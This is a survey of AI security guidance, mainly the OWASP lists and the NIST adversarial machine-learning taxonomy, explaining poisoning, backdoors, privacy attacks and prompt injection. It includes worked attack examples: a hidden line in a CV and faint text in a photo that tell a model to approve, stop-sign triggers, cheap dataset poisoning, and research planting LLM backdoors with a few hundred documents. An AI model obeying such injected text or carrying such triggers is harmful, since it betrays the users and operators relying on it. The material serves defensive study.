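# Security standards and testing guidance for LLM applications and machine learning systems

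## What published AI security guidance is and the terms it uses

Published AI security guidance consists of risk lists, attack classifications, test procedures and requirements for software that contains a machine learning model. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training on data, unlike ordinary code, which follows rules a programmer wrote. Government institutes, standards bodies and volunteer communities produce the guidance, and developers, security testers, buyers and auditors use it.

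Much of the recent guidance concerns large language models (LLMs), which produce text one fragment at a time, and LLM applications, which combine an LLM with prompts, data sources, tools and ordinary code. The rest covers predictive systems such as fraud detectors and image classifiers. These attract less attention, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues judged in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) that they still made up most industrial use of AI in March 2025.

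### The publishers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an open community of volunteers and security professionals that publishes lists, guides and standards anyone may choose to adopt. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops guidance by consensus for voluntary use, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their report for NIST does not have the force of law. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains public reference catalogues, including the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of software flaws that developers may use or ignore. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a formal standards body whose members agree on documents such as TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. These documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator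 or contract adopts them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops standards by consensus among national standards bodies, and these can gain legal weight in the same way.

Voluntary guidance can become binding. For example, if a customer writes a voluntary OWASP standard into a contract, the supplier must comply with it. Standards can also include text from other publishers. By August 2025, the OWASP AI Exchange, an online reference on AI threats and controls, had contributed 50 pages to standards for the EU's AI Act and 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security.

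### Why ordinary application security leaves gaps

An LLM application is still software, with databases, passwords and servers that attackers can target in the usual ways, so the OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to apply conventional security controls to the whole AI system before adding new ones. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to the existing cybersecurity literature. The risks that conventional practice misses come from the model itself.

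A developer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to some lines of code and correct them. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single parameter contains the fault. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) mentions a well-known classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Attackers can look for accidental shortcuts like this and exploit them, and researchers have altered images so that a vision model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

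Confidential data is also hard to protect because training builds aspects of it into the model. An outsider may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set by submitting that person's data to the model and studying the output, without breaking into the database. Deleting the record after training does not remove its influence on the model. McGraw and colleagues point out that the dependable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which is expensive and often infeasible.

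Some cryptographic schemes can be proved secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for widely used machine learning algorithms. Without such proofs, developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

LLMs add a weakness of their own because they take instructions and data through the same channel. SQL injection is a similar, older problem in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written application runs them. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so the database cannot treat the user's text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why LLMs have no equivalent. The model receives one run of text and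 predicts what comes next, with no internal marker separating commands from the material to work on. In his example, a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model may comply.

Vassilev and colleagues liken this flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous. He writes that many security professionals wrongly assume the two problems are conceptually similar, and that defences that ignore the differences can fail badly. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit the damage a misled model can cause. An earlier NCSC post suggested that testers may need methods closer to social engineering, in which they persuade a model to ignore its instructions.

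A conventional test of a web form normally gives the same result each time, but many LLM applications choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once can succeed later with identical wording. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* therefore tells testers to run each attack several times and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that worked. If an attack succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, and attempts are independent, a single test will miss it 95% of the time and a series of ten will still miss it about 60% of the time. This problem mostly affects generative systems, since many predictive models return the same answer to the same input.

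### The life of a model and where attackers get in

In January 2020, before LLM applications were common, McGraw and colleagues divided a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data in the world through datasets, learning algorithm and model to outputs. They listed 78 risks across these components and the system as a whole. Five years later, Vassilev and colleagues described a longer chain, and different organisations often control different parts of it.

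Developers of large models collect text and images from many public sources, and anyone who can edit or publish one of those sources can try to influence the resulting model. This is the simplest route to poisoning, which means tampering with training data, model parameters or stored reference data to change what a system later does. The harm depends partly on the fraction of the data that the attacker controls, which McGraw and colleagues urge engineers to estimate.

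In pre-training, the developer runs a learning algorithm over this data to produce a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. An attacker with access to the training code or its third-party libraries can tamper with this process without changing the data. Such tampering can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then does what the attacker arranged. Ordinary accuracy checks will not reveal the backdoor unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

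Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, it commonly includes training on example answers written by people, then on human judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it partly to suppress harmful output. Attackers can poison these smaller sets too, and a customer with permission to fine-tune a model may use that training to remove its restraints. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's foundation model can also inherit whatever an attacker put in it, which McGraw and colleagues call a transfer learning attack.

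The developer then releases the model, and how it does so determines what attackers can access. Attackers can study and modify the parameters if the developer publishes them. If the developer instead keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access to the model, outsiders can only send queries and read the answers, although enough queries may let them build a working imitation.

Many developers integrate a model into an application using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Others build an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Both designs create new openings for attack, because anyone who can edit a company wiki or send an email to the right address may be able to put text into the model's input, and an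 agent may be able to act on it.

Evasion and prompt injection are the attacks most specific to the stage when the application is running. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as in the stop sign example. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model depart from its developer's intent. It is direct when the attacker types it, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as in the example of the hidden line in the CV. In an indirect attack, the person using the system is usually a bystander or the victim.

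These stages overlap in practice. Some systems keep learning while in service, and a patient user can gradually retrain them through ordinary use. Documents also define terms differently. In OWASP AI Exchange's testing pages, "model poisoning" includes manipulation of the training data, while Vassilev and colleagues treat data poisoning and model poisoning as separate. They also prefer "direct prompting attack" for a broad class of hostile user input that OWASP would generally call prompt injection. A reader comparing two documents should check the definitions before concluding that one omits a threat.

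### Four kinds of document

The guidance on AI inherited its forms from web security, where OWASP has published for more than twenty years.

| Kind of document | Question it helps to settle | What a user has at the end | Web security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness list | Which risks deserve attention first? | A set of priorities, with no evidence about any particular system | OWASP Top 10 |
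| Attack taxonomy | Who could attack, at what stage, with what access and to what end? | A list of threats to consider, under agreed names | MITRE's CWE is the nearest relative, though it classifies weaknesses |
| Testing guide | How does a tester check for a given failure? | Findings from particular tests of a particular version | OWASP Web Security Testing Guide |
| Verification standard | Does the system meet each requirement? | A record of requirements met and not met | OWASP Application Security Verification Standard |

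Organisations have treated the Top 10 as an industry standard since it first appeared in 2003, against the advice of its publisher, OWASP. The 2021 edition explained that the list is difficult to use as a standard because it names risks, some of which are hard to test for. Most forms of testing cannot detect "insecure design", one of that year's ten entries, and an assessor has to interview staff and examine past incidents to find out whether a company's security logging works. OWASP called the list a "bare minimum" for penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and discouraged toolmakers from claiming full coverage of it.

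The entries have also become vaguer over time. According to *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a commentary by the security firm NVISO, the Top 10 began as a list of vulnerabilities to fix immediately, but half of its categories now each cover more than 30 CWE entries. A buyer who orders a test "according to the Top 10" has therefore specified very little. This breadth is less of a problem when the list is used to raise awareness, which is how OWASP (2025) still presents the current edition.

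MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)* is a crosswalk, a table connecting the entries of one document to those of another. It links the categories in the release candidate of that edition to individual CWE entries. A taxonomy of attacks goes further than a catalogue of weaknesses because it describes the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues sort each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Their taxonomy gives evasion the identifier NISTAML.022, which two teams can cite to be sure they mean the same thing, though citing it doesn't establish whether either team's model is vulnerable.

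The Web Security Testing Guide gives penetration testers numbered scenarios, which OWASP's *Web Application Security Testing* arranges in twelve categories, including information gathering, authentication, input validation and API testing. As of July 2025, the latest stable release was 4.2, and OWASP was preparing version 5.0. Good test results show what the testers tried and what happened, but they can't rule out other vulnerabilities, and they start to go out of date as soon as the developers change the application.

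The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which reached version 5.0.0 on 30 May 2025, consists of requirements that an assessor can check. Requirement 1.2.5 begins, "Verify that the application protects against OS command injection", an attack in which a web application passes a hostile command to the server's operating system. It then names the coding techniques that count as protection. The Top 10 covers the same danger in a broad category called "Injection", and the testing guide has a category on input validation. Of the three, only the ASVS lets two parties agree in advance on what the finished software must do. OWASP intends it for procurement contracts, among other uses, and recommends citing the version with the requirement number, as in v5.0.0-1.2.5, because numbering can change between editions. OWASP lists organisations that use the ASVS but does not accredit them.

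The ASVS format suits risks with known fixes, but few AI security risks have them. If David C is right, no assessor could honestly mark "the application prevents prompt injection" as met. A workable requirement would have to be one that ordinary code can enforce, such as that a model processing email from strangers has no access to privileged tools.

### Three purposes

Documents of the same kind can still serve different ends, depending on what their users want to protect or find out.

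Trustworthiness testing covers security as well as properties such as fairness, accuracy, privacy, robustness and explainability. A bank does this kind of testing when it checks whether its loan model rejects equally creditworthy men and women at different rates, even though no attacker is involved.

Deployed-application security means protecting a running application, its data and its users from misuse of the model inside it. For example, the developers of a recruitment application might require a person to approve every interview invitation, so that hidden text in a CV cannot make the application send one without approval.

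Training-time security means protecting the data, code, parameters and suppliers that developers use to make a model. For example, a hospital can check where a downloaded foundation model came from and restrict who can edit the patient records it will use for fine-tuning.

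## The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10, the NIST attack taxonomy and the security of training

The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 is a list meant to raise awareness of ten kinds of attack on machine learning systems. Nearly all its examples involve predictive systems, such as spam filters, loan models and face recognition. OWASP wrote it for developers, engineers who build and run machine learning systems, and application security experts. It also covers "security hygiene" in engineering workflows, such as controlling who can change a dataset and checking the packages a project installs.

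The list is an unfinished draft. Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure and Rob van der Veer led the work on version 0.3, whose entries carry the year 2023. In July 2026 OWASP's project page still described the text as a draft under frequent modification, and no release seems to have followed version 0.3. Ecosyste.ms' *OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 Project*, a page of repository statistics, showed 49 open issues when it last synchronised.

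OWASP volunteers introduced an earlier project, the Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, in a webinar in September 2017. Talal Albacha led it, and OWASP planned to publish a draft, collect comments and release a final list every year. A more substantial forerunner is the 2020 risk analysis by McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), an American research group. It is organized by component, so an engineer can work through a design drawing and ask what could go wrong at each point. OWASP's ten named attacks are easier to remember but less helpful for finding the weak point in a particular system. OWASP's *AI Security References*, a reading list on the AI Exchange, still included both documents in August 2026, along with BIML's later analysis of LLMs.

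### The ten entries

| Entry | What the attacker does | Stage | Nearest class in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | Finished model | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| ML02 Data poisoning | Adds or changes training examples | Making the model | Data, backdoor or targeted poisoning (.013, .023, .024) |
| ML03 Model inversion | Works back from the model's answers to the data behind them | Finished model | Reconstruction (.032) |
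| ML04 Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training set | Finished model | Membership inference (.033) |
| ML05 Model theft | Obtains the parameters or builds a working copy | Finished model | Model extraction (.031) |
| ML06 AI supply chain | Replaces or modifies a library, model or dataset from an outside supplier | Making the model | Supply chain attacks (.05) |
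| ML07 Transfer learning | Plants behaviour in a model that somebody else will adapt | Making the model | Supply chain model poisoning (.051) |
| ML08 Model skewing | Sends false feedback to a system that retrains on it | Retraining during service | Targeted poisoning (.024) |
| ML09 Output integrity | Changes the answer after the model has produced it | In service, outside the model | None |
| ML10 Model poisoning | Changes the parameters | Making the model | Model poisoning (.011, .026) |

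Data poisoning, supply chain attacks, transfer learning attacks and model poisoning all happen while a model is being developed. In OWASP's data poisoning example, an attacker targets a spam filter by breaking into the data store or bribing the people who label the emails. In the supply chain example, the attacker uploads a modified copy of a common package, such as NumPy, to a public repository for developers to install. The transfer learning example describes a face recognition system that reuses what another model learned from manipulated photographs. In the model poisoning example, an attacker changes the parameters of a bank's cheque reader so that it reads a handwritten 5 as a 2.

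Input manipulation, model inversion, membership inference and model theft are attacks on a finished model. An attacker can often carry them out by sending queries, without access to the developer's data or computers.

The remaining two entries, model skewing and output integrity attacks, are harder to place. In model skewing, an attacker tampers with data that a system in service will later be retrained on. If a lender retrains its loan model on records of past decisions, for example, an applicant who inserts false records of risky borrowers getting loans improves the chances of similar borrowers next time. In an output integrity attack, the model works correctly, but the attacker alters its output, which in OWASP's example is a hospital diagnosis. The controls are conventional, such as digital signatures and encrypted connections.

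"Training-time security" is therefore a fair label for four of the ten entries, or five with model skewing. It fits better as a description of who has to act, because at least seven entries call for some work during training. These include input manipulation, for which OWASP recommends adversarial training, which means showing the model altered inputs with their correct labels while it learns. They also include membership inference, for which OWASP recommends regularisation, a training technique that discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely. A company that trains its own fraud detector can use most of this advice, much more than a company that rents access to somebody else's model.

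### Errors in the draft, and what still holds

The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 is an outdated draft, with mistakes that a finished edition might have corrected. The worst is in the entry on membership inference, which OWASP defines as manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information. A membership inference attacker doesn't need access to the training data. A team that relied on OWASP's definition might secure its data store but leave the model open to attack by letting strangers query it and read detailed confidence scores.

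Other entries have smaller faults. OWASP recommends regular backups against model theft, although copying a model leaves the original in place. In one of the two examples of model inversion, an advertiser trains its own bot detector and uses it to disguise bots from an advertising platform's detector, which is evasion rather than inversion. OWASP rates supply chain attacks as easy to detect in its sample scores, but says in the accompanying scenario that they can go unnoticed for a long time. It does caution that each score applies only to its own scenario. The glossary has a heading for each letter of the alphabet but no definitions.

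The draft also does not cover prompt injection, RAG or agents. OWASP has a separate list for LLM applications, which includes its own entry on poisoning.

The attacks the draft names still exist. A bank's fraud model still learns from labelled transactions and answers queries, and it may still retrain on its own results. Vassilev and colleagues, writing two years after the OWASP entries, describe attack classes that roughly match nine of the ten. The exception is output tampering, which is an ordinary software security problem. The draft therefore still seems useful for predictive systems, as long as a team uses it to decide what to discuss and takes definitions and controls from a better-maintained source.

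### The NIST taxonomy

The obvious source for those definitions is NIST AI 100-2, a report by Vassilev and colleagues whose current edition dates from March 2025. NIST intends it for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and as a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Since June 2025, the report's publication page has listed an error on the page containing the index of predictive attacks, so anyone citing identifiers from that index should check for a correction.

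The taxonomy has separate branches for predictive AI, which assigns a category or number to an input, and generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Some attacks appear in both branches. Within each branch, Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on the training stage from attacks on the deployment stage.

The NIST taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the system useless or too slow for other people. An integrity attack makes the system produce the results the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker tries to get past the owner's restrictions on the system, such as a refusal to give dangerous instructions.

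The attacker's capabilities determine which attacks are possible. For predictive systems, an attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the deployed model, or may only be able to send queries. Vassilev and colleagues also list "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. This is common in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared scanning service but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious. For generative systems, they add "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is running.

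The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to query the model. A grey-box attacker falls in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

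OWASP's spam filter example shows how the classification works. Suppose the attacker bribes a labeller to mark one advertiser's spam as legitimate, so that the next version of the filter lets similar messages through.

1. **System type.** The filter sorts emails into two categories, so it belongs in the predictive branch.
2. **Stage.** The false labels take effect when the developer trains the filter, which makes this a training-time attack.
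3. **Goal.** The attacker wants certain messages to get through while the filter otherwise works normally, so the goal is an integrity violation.
4. **Capabilities.** The attacker controls some of the training data and, through the bribe, its labels. The label limit does not apply.
5. **Knowledge.** The attacker has seen some training examples but does not know the filter's design or parameters, which makes this a grey-box attack.

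The result is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024). If the attacker instead wanted the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switched it off, the attack would target availability. Researchers demonstrated such an attack in 2008 by filling spam emails with words common in legitimate ones. If the attacker wanted every message containing a chosen phrase to get through, the attack would be backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). The attacker would then need control over later inputs as well as training data, because the phrase has to appear in the messages.

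The team can also use the classification to find the relevant defences. For targeted poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues suggest access controls, data checks and records of where data came from, but they warn that these attacks are notoriously hard to stop.

### The limits of defences

Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about defences against evasion because researchers have repeatedly broken them. One pair bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another group later defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. The original developers had often tested their defences only against weak or familiar attacks. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

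The NIST taxonomy lists three defences against evasion as resilient enough to be promising. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, makes the model harder to fool but usually reduces its accuracy on normal inputs, and generating the altered inputs takes a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result, though only for some inputs. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a model's behaviour, but it doesn't yet scale to large models.

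Some limits on securing language models may be permanent. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They still recommend testing before release, because it can make an attack require more resources than many attackers will commit, but they suggest that organisations with a lot at stake also need other safeguards.

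### What a finished model can reveal

Membership inference exploits models' tendency to be more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. This tendency arises because training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on the training examples. In a simple version, the attacker submits a record whose correct answer they know and calculates the loss as −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to that answer. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training set.

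For example, a hospital's model might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99 for one patient and 0.70 for another. The losses are about 0.01 and 0.36. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would conclude that only the first patient was in the training data. If everyone in that data had a rare disease, the attacker would have learned that patient's diagnosis.

A more elaborate method is to train thousands of imitation models, some with the record and some without it, and learn how their answers differ. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this takes far more computation than the simple attack and is about equally precise when the attacker can tolerate only a few false alarms. Newer methods need fewer imitation models, or only one, and some work even if the target gives no confidence scores.

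In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to recover what the training data looked like. The classic attack on a face recognition model produces a typical image for one of the model's categories. This image may resemble the person that category represents without reproducing any training photograph. Later researchers reconstructed actual training examples from some neural networks, but they needed access to the parameters. OWASP's example, in which an attacker recovers addresses and social security numbers from a face recognition model, probably overstates what the technique can do unless the model was built to return such details.

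For model theft, OWASP considers an attacker who gains access to the parameters, while Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on extraction through queries. They cite research showing that queries cannot produce an exact copy, and that extracting even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers can still get useful results by choosing their queries well, solving for some parameters algebraically, or measuring electromagnetic signals from the hardware. Extraction is often a step toward another attack, since a copy lets the attacker prepare white-box attacks against the original.

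The most rigorous protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness to a calculation. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

where *M* is the randomised calculation and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. With ε = 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an attacker learns very little about whether you took part. Smaller values give more privacy and usually less accuracy. Organisations often choose large values to keep their results useful, and Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. Put into this formula, that value allows a factor of more than 300 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The real leakage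 may be much smaller than the worst case, so they recommend measuring it, for instance by inserting artificial records into the training set and checking whether the model reveals them. Differential privacy does not prevent model theft, because it protects the data and not the model.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each intended to reduce the model's error on the examples it has just processed. Suppose an attacker adds 100 photographs of stop signs to a training set, each with a small yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". The model learns from thousands of clean photographs that a sign of this shape and colour means "stop". Only the yellow square distinguishes the attacker's photographs, so the easiest way to reduce the error on them is to associate the square with "speed limit". The association has no effect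 on signs without a square. Once the model is in use, the attacker can put a yellow sticker on a real stop sign and the model will misread it.

BadNets demonstrated this technique on image classifiers in 2017. Later versions are harder to notice. Some vary the position of the trigger, some use everyday objects such as sunglasses as the trigger, and some leave all the labels correct, which usually requires more poisoned examples.

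Testing on clean photographs cannot reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the yellow square. Testing on part of the poisoned data may not help either. If the developer randomly sets aside a tenth of the photographs for testing, about ten of the attacker's will be among them, still labelled "speed limit", so the test will count the attacker's answer as correct.

OWASP recommends checking for data poisoning with a separate validation set. This works against crude poisoning that damages the whole model, which Vassilev and colleagues say standard performance measures usually detect, but it does little against a backdoor. They also cite research showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The model learns the yellow square because it helps predict the training labels, just as the husky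 classifier learned to rely on snow.

Most of the poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues document outside the laboratory were simpler. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours by talking to it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted altered ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family of malware. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. These attacks resemble OWASP's model skewing entry more closely than a secret backdoor in a training set, which suggests that teams whose models retrain automatically should examine that feedback first.

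### Controls on training data

Provenance controls establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. They matter because many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after the publisher made the list, and some of the domain names will have expired by then. An attacker can buy those domains and put different images at the same addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, this method could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60.

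Vassilev and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes against this attack. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The publisher records a hash for each image, and the developer recalculates it after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match. A match shows that the image is the one the publisher saw, but not that it was harmless, so a poisoned image that an attacker posts before the publisher collects it will pass the check.

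Validation controls examine the data itself. OWASP recommends having several people label the same examples, so that bribing one of them is less effective, and watching for sudden changes in the mix of data or labels. Other methods look for examples that differ statistically from the rest, or remove examples that reduce accuracy when added to the training set. Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work best when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, so a careful attacker who uses only a few examples is more likely to escape detection.

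An ensemble, a group of models that vote on each answer, can give a firmer guarantee. The developer divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so that one poisoned record can affect only one model. If a bank trains 100 fraud detectors this way, and 80 call a transaction fraudulent while 20 call it legitimate, an attacker would have to change 30 votes to produce a tie. That would take at least 30 poisoned records spread across 30 parts of the data. But each detector learns from only 1% of the data. Vassilev and colleagues regard extending methods like this to very large models as an open challenge.

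Developers can also inspect the finished model. Some tools search for a small pattern that reliably makes the model give the same answer to many different inputs, which may be the attacker's trigger. Most were designed for image classifiers and assume a fixed pattern, so they may miss a trigger that moves or changes. If a tool finds a backdoor, the developer can try to remove it by retraining the model or deleting parts of the network. Vassilev and colleagues advise application designers to treat a model as an untrusted component.

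### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Until recently, most researchers measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large language models look relatively safe, since larger models train on more text and an attacker would need to supply more poisoned text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

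The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

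Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. Based on the outputs, they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

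The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference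 to the attack.

McGraw and colleagues advise estimating the fraction of the data an attacker controls, but for backdoors the number of poisoned documents now looks more informative. A developer therefore cannot rely on a larger dataset to dilute the poison. The fraction may still matter for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, is about how a model's general quality declines as the poisoned share of its data rises.

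Souly and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's important limits. Gibberish is simple to teach, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also small by commercial standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

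*SilentCall*, published in September 2026, tested more complicated behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to make hidden tool calls in response to a trigger. The researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples over 161 runs and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and successful backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, they were not enough.

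This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, at least for this model. It also suggests that 250 is not a general threshold, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The harmless examples mattered because they trained the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. With too few of them, the model showed the backdoor behavior even without the trigger, which made the attack easy to detect. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned data to install the backdoor, but no more than the amount of harmless data.

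*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tests whether such backdoors survive later training. The researchers poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then measured the attack after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. They recorded how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 32 attempts did. These rates can differ widely. For example, an attack that works 5% of the time would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts.

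Their experiments with poisoning rates below 0.1% used only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so it is risky to infer a threshold from them. In *SilentCall*, runs close to the threshold succeeded or failed depending on the seed, and the training loss did not predict which would happen.

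## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and the security of deployed applications

A company that builds a customer service assistant on a rented language model rarely has any say in how the supplier trained the model. It does control the rest of the application, including the documents the assistant reads, the tools it can use and what other software does with its answers. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is an awareness list for people who build and protect such applications, including developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026.

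The 2026 edition treats the model as a component inside an application. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads refer readers to OWASP's separate list for agentic applications once a model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Many products are close to that boundary, such as an assistant that mostly answers questions but can also issue refunds. Respan (2026), which sells monitoring and attack testing for LLM applications, reports that OWASP advises reading both lists.

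### Three editions

OWASP published the first edition of the Top 10 in 2023. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. He recalled that prompt injection had seemed as avoidable as SQL injection. He now thinks it is unavoidable, a view close to David C's.

The 2025 edition, dated November 2024, added entries on leaked system prompts and on the searchable stores that RAG relies on. It replaced "Overreliance", which was about users trusting a model too much, with "Misinformation", which is about the output itself. It also moved model theft from its own entry into "Unbounded Consumption" and divided "Insecure Plugin Design" between the entries on excessive agency and the supply chain.

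OWASP added no new categories in 2026 but widened several existing ones. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the penetration testing company Citadelo.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Rank of the nearest 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | 8 |
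| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | None |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | 2 |

### Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure

An LLM application puts the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, into the same context window as the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and earlier conversation. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Prompt injection exploits the lack of any separation between these sources in the context window.

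An insurer's assistant might read customers' emails and photographs, look up policy terms and approve small claims. A customer could send it a photograph of a dented car with writing, too faint for a person to notice, that instructs the model to approve the claim. The 2026 edition added attacks like this, in which the instructions arrive in an image or audio file. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a web security vendor, describes such routes as mostly undefended.

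Some injections also outlast the conversation in which they arrive. If the insurer's assistant saves notes about each customer, the hidden instruction may end up in the notes and influence every later conversation that uses them, even after the original photograph is deleted.

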